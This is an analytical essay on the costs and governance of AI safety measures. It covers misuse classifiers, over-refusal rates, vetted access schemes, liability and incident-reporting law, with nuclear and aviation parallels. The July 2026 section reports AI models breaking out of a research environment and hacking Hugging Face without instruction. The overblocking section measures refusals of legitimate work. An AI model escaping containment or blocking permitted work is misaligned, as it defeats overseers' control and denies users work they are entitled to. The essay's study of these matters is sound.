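AI use grew while public opinion of it worsened. Gallup found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. People can use AI for everyday tasks, such as writing a letter, even if they dislike where the technology is going.

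Spending grew even faster. Kahn reports that by August 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. That was up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. Britain's government was meanwhile studying what its economy would lose without the best American models, which makes sense only if businesses already depend on them.

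This growth shows that fear has not stopped the use of AI, but it doesn't show how much faster use would have grown without fear. It also doesn't guarantee that use will keep growing. American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975.

Where use lags, the reasons are mostly practical. A US Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2023–24 found that businesses with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their business. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of those businesses have probably changed their minds.

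Patients are cautious about AI in medicine, but they are afraid of a wrong diagnosis, not of a catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked people how they would want their scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, 14 percent wanted only the human, and 81 percent wanted both. Keeping a doctor involved costs money, and some patients may die if the doctor overrules a better tool. Doctors have taken up AI quickly. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share using it in their work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. Before using it more, they wanted protection for patients' data and software that worked with their records systems.

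### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like nuclear plants. They are large, expensive and fixed in one place, and their neighbours bear the nuisance while their customers live elsewhere. In March, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one.

Quinnipiac asked the opponents about three possible reasons, and 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Fear of AI was not on the list, so the poll can't rule it out as a reason. However, other evidence also points to costs and local effects. Navigator Research found that higher utility bills were the leading concern in both parties. A Quinnipiac polling analyst attributed the opposition in Pennsylvania to noise, water, taxes and people not understanding the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

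The timing of changes in opinion is better evidence of why people oppose data centres than the reasons they give. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points since the spring, to 61 percent, while expectations about AI's effect on the country had hardly changed. If fear of AI were driving the opposition, those expectations should have worsened as opposition rose.

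The investor Gavin Baker nevertheless blames Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, which he thinks has fed the opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the dislike came from a lack of trust, and that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises. Distrust may well make people less willing to put up with noise and higher bills from data centres. Quinnipiac found in September that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

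Whatever the motive, opposition to data centres is influencing politicians. Pennsylvania adopted new rules for data centres in its 2026–27 budget, and politicians of both parties across the country reversed their earlier support, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If enough communities refuse data centres, computing power will become scarcer and AI more expensive for everyone. But a developer that one county turns away can try another, because a data centre need not be near its users.

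### Laws, lawsuits and a withheld model

American lawmakers have placed few restrictions on AI models themselves. In 2025 California passed a law on the most advanced models, but the federal government had no equivalent by August 2026. Kahn repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei says the rules Anthropic supports often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. If so, the burden would fall mostly on firms that could afford it.

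Other legal pressure on AI companies has little to do with catastrophe. Authors and publishers who sue over copyright want control of their work or payment for it. In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that restricts romantic conversation and adds safeguards around self-harm, while it faced legal scrutiny over how its chatbot treated young people. Fear for children shaped that product. Workers' fear of losing jobs may have more political weight than concerns about copyright or children, since 70 percent of Americans said in a March Quinnipiac poll that AI would reduce the number of jobs.

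One lawsuit is directly about catastrophe. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order would be the clearest form of suppression, but the case was only weeks old in early December and cannot have contributed to any shortfall in use so far.

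In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a finished model. The restriction helped prompt Britain's study. The nearest nuclear parallel is the uranium embargo on India, which lasted for decades. British customers lost much less, but British officials worried that a delay would leave companies more open to attackers who use AI. If so, a restriction meant to prevent misuse could increase it, and Δp would be negative.

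### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to, so this was an accident, not misuse. It was the closest thing until then to a test of CNAS's prediction, though far smaller than the disaster CNAS had in mind.

OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added closer monitoring and more secure test environments. It said it added the controls because of both the break-in and an unreleased model, Astra, which posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. Concern about misuse therefore slowed a developer, but only briefly, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

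Governments did much less. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late September, Parekh (2026) describes them as mostly debating, drafting and waiting, even though OpenAI had by then paused training a second time. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Public opinion hardly changed. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, a difference within the margin of error.

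Three Mile Island also did little physical harm, so the lack of deaths does not fully explain the mild reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. The NRC controlled the licences of every unfinished reactor in the country, while no American agency has that power over AI models. Residents near the reactor also feared for their own safety, whereas few people outside the AI industry had any personal reason to fear an attack on Hugging Face.

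An accident that cut off hospitals or emptied bank accounts would be a harsher test. The response to the events of July may also be incomplete, because many of the costs that followed Three Mile Island appeared only when utilities finished their plants in the 1980s.

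## What safeguards against AI misuse cost legitimate users

American lawmakers had put few limits on AI models by late 2026, but the companies that sell the models had added many of their own. These companies block some requests because a user might be planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of the people this inconveniences are biologists, doctors and security engineers.

### How a developer blocks a request

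Developers first train a model to decline clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then check users' requests and the model's answers and block whatever looks dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time and ask some users to verify their identity. Each method misses some misuse, so developers use them together.

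Anthropic builds a biology classifier by writing rules that describe permitted and forbidden content, generating examples from those rules, and training the classifier on them. It then chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also more students. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin for that model was much larger than in any earlier launch.

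A blocked user usually still gets an answer. When a classifier flags a biology question, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 5, an older model that knows less about dangerous biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. A user whose question is flagged by mistake therefore gets Opus 5's answer instead of Fable 5's. The loss is greater if the mistake stops a long task halfway through.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

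Suppose users send a model a million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest would stop 9 or 10 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Roughly one blocked request in 500 would be malicious, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate blocks thousands of them.

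| Share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per million | Legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | about 5,300 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | about 530 |
| 0.05% | 500 | about 53 |

Catching every malicious request would barely change the last column, because there are only 10. Almost all the improvement has to come from reducing false positives.

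Wrongly blocking 5,000 requests can still be worthwhile. If each wrong block costs the user $2 in lost time and a slightly worse answer, the total is $10,000, or about $1,050 for each malicious request stopped. For a catastrophe that would cost $2 trillion, that expense is justified if stopping a malicious request cuts the chance of the catastrophe by at least about one in two billion. If each wrong block instead costs a scientist $2,000, the reduction has to be at least about one in two million. That is harder to assume, because most people who ask a chatbot about weapons would never come close to building one.

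A developer can be right to install a classifier but wrong to widen its safety margin. Suppose a wider margin lets the classifier catch 99 percent of malicious requests instead of 95 percent, but makes it wrongly block 5 percent of legitimate ones instead of 0.5 percent. For every million requests, the change stops 0.4 more malicious ones and blocks 45,000 more legitimate ones, or about 112,000 for each extra malicious request stopped. At $2 per wrongly blocked request, each extra malicious request stopped costs about $225,000, more than 200 times the average cost under the narrower margin.

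Errors also add up for heavy users of AI. If an AI agent makes 200 requests during a job and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one interruption is 63 percent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). In practice the errors are not independent, because they are concentrated in certain fields. A virologist sees them often, though a programmer designing web pages may never see one.

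### What developers have measured

Most published figures come from AI developers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an early version of the company's filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for a successor.

These rates are averages over all traffic, and few requests are about biology, so biologists may be wrongly blocked much more often than average. If 2 percent of requests were about biology and every wrong block fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that the filter wrongly blocked 2.5 percent of biology requests, 50 times the published rate.

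Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it wanted to release the model for other work before it had finished a more precise classifier. It retrained the classifier in August, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85 percent fewer biology requests were sent to Opus 5 instead in the company's own testing. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

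Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, adds that users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the new model look for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules treated as suspect, so the figure overstates how much more accurate the classifier became. Both percentages are also measured from a baseline that Anthropic has described only loosely. An 85 percent cut leaves 15 of every 100 blocks, which is still a lot if the original filter blocked nearly everything.

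Anthropic's benchmark scores give a better idea of what ordinary users lose, because Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. On one set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, so the safeguards eliminated about one success in twelve. The gap was smaller for the next pair on a set of scientific research tasks, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These tests cover many subjects, and someone who works only on virology would lose more.

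The loss also depends on how good the substitute is. Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent on the scientific tasks and Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent, a difference close to the margin of error, so a scientist switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may have lost little on work like that. In protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent. The gap was wider in a cybersecurity test, 76.3 percent to 67.6 percent.

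Outside researchers measure excessive refusal by asking models harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues put 250 of these questions to several models, and Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent. These tests catch models that react to alarming words, but they are less useful for judging a biology classifier, whose hardest cases are requests that resemble weapons work because the science is the same. For example, researchers have to grow the pathogen to make a live vaccine.

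### Complaints from developers and scientists

Users complained loudly about overblocking in the summer of 2026, and it became a running joke. One observer quipped that Fable 5 still would not explain how babies are made. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes harmless requests setting off the biology safeguards and some sessions stopping mid-task.

Security developers had more at stake. A developer of security software wrote in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that Opus 4.8 refused most prompts. Anthropic ran a scheme for verified security professionals, but Anthropic referred Cursor users back to Cursor, which had no way for them to apply. Anthropic has since opened the scheme to users of other companies' tools where the toolmaker takes part. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph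 Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's models partly because of the interruptions.

These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to speak up, and none includes a figure for the lost work. But Perla's remark suggests that some customers will switch suppliers, which puts commercial pressure on a developer to loosen its filters even if they aren't too strict.

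OpenAI also warned that its cybersecurity filters might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

The government's temporary restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 caused the most complete interruption. The order came on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, until 1 July. Before restoring access, it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

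### Vetted access for professionals

Tiered access means giving vetted users capabilities that a developer withholds from the general public. It can sharply reduce wrong blocks because legitimate specialists send many of the requests that look dangerous. Suppose that verified professionals account for 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks in the earlier example, and for one of the 10 malicious requests. If the developer lifts the filter for them, wrong blocks fall to 1,000, and the filter still stops about 8.6 malicious requests, down from 9.5. The vetting has to be good, though, because an attacker who passes it faces no filter.

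Anthropic's current pair of models, released in November 2026, works this way. Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three-tier scheme through which security professionals apply.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
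|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also records how members use the models, except for some customers who already had an exemption. An individual who applies needs a paid subscription, a government photo ID and a phone in case a live selfie is required. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for the top tier.

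Approval can be quick for people with a public record. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, a researcher describes being blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. The newsletter attributes the approval to published work linked to a known organisation.

Biologists waited longer for Anthropic's best model. As late as August 2026, Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, even if they had joined its support programme for scientists. By then it had enrolled the first participants in a separate life sciences scheme, developed with the US government, through which life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. Specialists therefore went without the best model for at least two months after its launch, and most of them for longer.

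OpenAI moved earlier from limiting what its models would do towards checking who was using them. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests from vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Its biology scheme is narrower and is meant for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, they must have a research purpose that fits their mission, have controls against misuse by their own staff, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI handles access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, separately.

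### Who is left out

An independent security researcher can get Anthropic's Defense tier but not permission to write exploits, which some researchers do for a living. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a published discovery can reach the Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, so talented graduates who have just started a company would have to wait.

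In biology, OpenAI's scheme excludes anyone without an institutional affiliation. Small laboratories may also struggle with the paperwork. A university or drug company already employs people to run background checks and review staff access, but a four-person laboratory would have to assign those jobs to its scientists. The select-agent rules for dangerous pathogens imposed a similar burden.

Safeguards can also exclude legitimate users because of where they are. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the reasons an organisation may not get access, and several have little to do with its conduct. Anthropic considers the laws where the organisation operates, whether somebody might divert the capability and whether a government could compel access. These are sensible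 worries, but a hospital's security team in an authoritarian country cannot do anything about them, and it may face more attacks than an American team.

High prices exclude other users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that approval requirements and high prices have widened the gap between the haves and have-nots of cybersecurity. Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by letting organisations that repair open-source software apply for $35 million in credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since much of the internet runs on open-source software, those repairs also protect people who would never qualify for Mythos.

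### One skill, two uses

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70 percent of websites use, show why it is so hard to separate attack from defence. Security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open on purpose, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

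To find the flaws, the researchers had to read a large body of code and notice the mistakes, and criminals hoping to exploit them would have needed the same skill. A filter strict enough to stop the criminals from searching would also have stopped the audits. In July, searching for vulnerabilities set off Fable 5's classifier, so if the PHP researchers had relied on that model, they would have ended up working with Opus 4.8.

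Since September, Anthropic has tried to separate the two uses at a later step. Its generally available models can help anyone find flaws, but only approved users get help writing code that exploits them. This helps defenders more than attackers, since a maintainer can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. The separation is imperfect because a company with hundreds of suspected flaws may need to test which ones are dangerous before deciding what to repair first. The Defense tier covers some of that testing.

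A safeguard that blocks defenders can increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. If a filter keeps one criminal from finding a flaw but also keeps ten maintainers from finding and fixing it, Δp in the test for distortion could be negative. Anthropic says organisations have used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (Insurance Journal, 2026). Attackers can no longer exploit the ones that have been repaired, whichever model they use.

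### How much attackers gain from AI

A safeguard's benefit depends on how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. Some of the evidence on uplift comes from trials in which volunteers attempt part of an attacker's work, with or without AI.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon and had experts grade them. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while those who also had the model averaged 63 percent. The company could not rule out that the model would give a novice serious help, so it turned on stricter biology safeguards. However, even a good written plan leaves most of the work of acquiring a weapon undone.

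*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a larger trial of practical skill, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a series of tasks like those needed to make a virus. Four people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). These numbers were too small for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40 percent, though the range ran from slightly lowering it to more than doubling it.

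The two trials are consistent if the models of 2025 were better at explaining biology than at making up for poor lab skills. They are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and, without safeguards, could give an attacker "significant uplift". Anthropic bases this on its own assessments, and it has an interest in how readers interpret them because it sells the model and presents it as safe. In its tests, Mythos 5.1 was more capable still but did not reach the next risk level in its safety policy.

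The case for uplift is stronger in cybersecurity, because the work happens entirely on computers and a model can do it without a skilled person to carry it out. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But attackers can often switch to another model. The June order against Fable 5 followed a report that the model had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, all eight other models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration, so blocking it in Fable 5 would not have protected anyone.

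Safeguards are more useful when a model can do something no other model can. Free models that anyone can download are some months behind the best commercial ones, so a developer that blocks a new ability withholds it from most attackers for about that long. In cybersecurity, vetted defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws. In biology the delay helps less, because new vaccines and detection systems usually take years to develop and deploy. Safeguards also help over a longer period by making an attacker's work less reliable. If a plot needs answers to three forbidden questions and the filter has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of getting all three answers is one in 8,000. Real filters are less dependable, since one that misses the first question will often miss the next two for the same reason. But each question the filter catches gives the developer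 a reason to look at the account.

The filter also lets a company release a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic says it would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months without its very broad biology filter. If so, programmers and office workers got the model sooner because biologists could not use all of it, and the filter increased the total use of AI that summer. Biologists still bore nearly all of the burden. The August update suggests that much of this burden was avoidable. Within nine weeks of the launch, Anthropic had removed 85 percent of the biology fallbacks, and in its own tests the classifier still generally caught the dangerous requests.

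## Which safety regimes protect beneficial uses

Anthropic could correct its biology filter within nine weeks because it had written the rule, could measure the mistakes and needed nobody's permission to change it. Few safety rules are that easy to correct. A safety regime consists of rules and the people who write, check and enforce them. Five questions help to show whether it protects useful work as well as the public:

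- How much expected harm does it prevent?
- How much legitimate use does it cost?
- Can the rules change after people have committed their money?
- Can somebody loosen a rule when evidence shows that it is too strict?
- Who bears the cost of delay?

The test for distortion compares expected harm with lost use. How a safety regime handles timing, loosening and delay helps determine how much use is lost. India's morphine law did so much damage partly because officials faced no consequences for withholding licences.

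### How flying became safer while it grew

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA, much as the warning about Three Mile Island's relief valve never reached the plant's operators.

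The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a confidential reporting system. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has received about two million reports.

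A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It cannot write rules, so it has none of its own to defend. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in damages suits, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

Before an airline can fly a new model, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets its standards, a process called type certification. For a large airliner, the standards in force when the manufacturer applies generally hold for five years, so a new rule seldom affects a half-designed plane. If the FAA later finds a dangerous fault, it can order backfits, or changes to planes already in service. Engineers can work out one repair for thousands of identical aircraft, whereas American reactors differed from one another.

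The FAA has also loosened safety rules in response to evidence. For decades it required most twin-engined airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport in case an engine failed. As jet engines became much more reliable, the agency raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 for aircraft whose engines had a low enough measured failure rate. Airlines could then fly smaller, cheaper planes straight across the Atlantic.

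Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. With 4.5 billion boardings a year, there would be nearly 13,000 deaths at the old risk, compared with about 330 at the new one. Better engines, radar and flight simulators also reduced the risk, so these figures don't measure how many lives the rules saved. But strict rules did not prevent passenger numbers from growing more than fourteenfold.

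The Boeing 737 MAX exposed weaknesses in the same system. Boeing had it certified as a version of a 1967 design, so older standards still applied to many parts. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated too steep an angle. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software was. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people.

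FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the model for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Holding standards steady protects a manufacturer's investment, but it can also let an old design avoid new standards for too long.

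### When an industry inspects itself

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public never sees the grades, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to belong to INPO, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

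INPO can also embarrass a company that ignores it. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. INPO, which had been warning the owner for years, took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

American reactors ran at about 56 percent of their full output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Over the same period, a typical reactor's unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to fewer than one. Safety and output improved together because a reactor that doesn't shut down unexpectedly makes more electricity. For the 104 reactors running in 2000, the gain equalled the output of about 38 extra reactors, nearly as many as the 42 unfinished ones that utilities cancelled after the accident.

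INPO cannot take all the credit, because the NRC was imposing hundreds of new requirements in the same years. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram also found that selling plants to companies in competitive markets, and bringing more plants under the same owners, raised output by about 10 percent. INPO's inspectors, like the NRC's, missed severe corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the plant where the relief valve had stuck before Three Mile Island. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

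AI developers would find it harder to copy INPO because they compete for the same customers. Most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a utility lost nothing by sharing a good procedure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

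INPO's members also knew that the NRC could close their plants, but no American agency has that power over AI developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company's defection could endanger the public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, since Amodei is calling for a slowdown while his company is ahead of its competitors.

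### Capped liability and pooled insurance

In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and manufacturers refused to build while one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry has to pay. The limit is the most insurance that the industry can obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on what AI law can learn from other dangerous industries. The cover now has two layers:

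- The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each plant.
- If the damage is greater, the owner of every reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor.

With 94 reactors, the pool totals about $16 billion. Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims for anything above that. The pool gives each owner a financial reason to care about the safety of the others' reactors. The largest test so far was Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million.

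Critics call the cap a subsidy, because people who live near reactors, or taxpayers, carry the risk above it. Its size depends mostly on how likely a huge accident is:

subsidy per reactor per year = p × (H − cap)

Here p is the yearly chance of the accident and H is its cost. Fukushima cost about $160 billion, so the uncovered part of a similar American accident would be about $144 billion. If such accidents happened once in 7,000 reactor-years, the worldwide rate up to 2011, the subsidy would be about $20 million a year per reactor, or roughly $2.60 per megawatt-hour for a large plant. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, which would imply one such accident in 240,000 reactor-years if the uncovered cost were $144 billion. The $20 million figure is probably too high for American plants, since the worldwide rate includes Chernobyl,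 but it is still small compared with the construction cost of a plant like Vogtle.

Trout wants to adapt this law to AI. He would make developers of the most advanced models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so only the developer would pay. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance.

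He supports compulsory insurance partly because a company that can go bankrupt loses only what it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a loss ten times larger. The companies that move fastest are also likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for it before anything goes wrong. He also expects insurers to inspect developers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

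The premium would depend heavily on a guess at the odds of a catastrophe. For a $200 billion loss, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 implies a premium of at least $200 million, and one in 100 implies at least $2 billion. That is roughly 0.3 to 3 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion. Nuclear insurers can base their estimates on how pumps, valves and pipes fail, though those estimates took time to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf write in a report for the AI Now Institute that the first full American study of reactor accident risks, in 1975, overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that the NRC backed away from it in 1979. Nobody has a model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold that is comparable to the models of reactor accidents.

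Insurance could also hold back useful work. An insurer pays for the catastrophe but loses nothing when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher, so it has an incentive to ask for a wider safety margin. A regulator who reviewed insurers' demands could limit this.

Amodei would keep ordinary fault-based liability and add regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient alone. Under a fault rule, victims would have to prove what went wrong inside a company that holds most of the evidence, which is a good argument for the strict liability Trout favors.

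### Publishing risks and reporting incidents

By late 2026 lawmakers and AI companies were working with three main designs for governing the most advanced models.

| | Transparency laws | Approval before release | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm addressed | Accidents and weak safeguards that companies might hide | Misuse of a new model, or loss of control over it | Loss of control over models far more able than people |
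| Legitimate use lost | Almost none | Whatever a delayed model would have done | Whatever models above the limit would have done |
| Possible late changes | New definitions of who must report | New tests while a model is in training | A limit that moves while a model is in training |
| Who bears delay | Hardly anyone | Users and the developer's investors | Users, and careful developers if rivals ignore the limit |

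California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a transparency law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these larger developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report before releasing a new model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employers may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks.

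AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* adds that developers must send the state a quarterly assessment of the risks from models they use internally. This requirement matters because OpenAI's July break-in began in a research environment, not in a released product.

The law is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then set up a working group to design a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Legislators dropped the older bill's yearly outside audits, its duties before training began, its rule that companies must be able to shut a model down completely, and its fines of up to 30 percent of the cost of the computing.

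SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about eight minutes. The European Union's AI Act is tougher. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or nearly $2 billion for the same company.

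Transparency rules place little burden on legitimate users at first, but a fixed computing threshold can cover more of them as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in ten years, and the rules could then cover universities. The ALARA rule on radiation likewise became stricter as filters got cheaper. California's revenue test shields small organisations from the heaviest duties. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them, while the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

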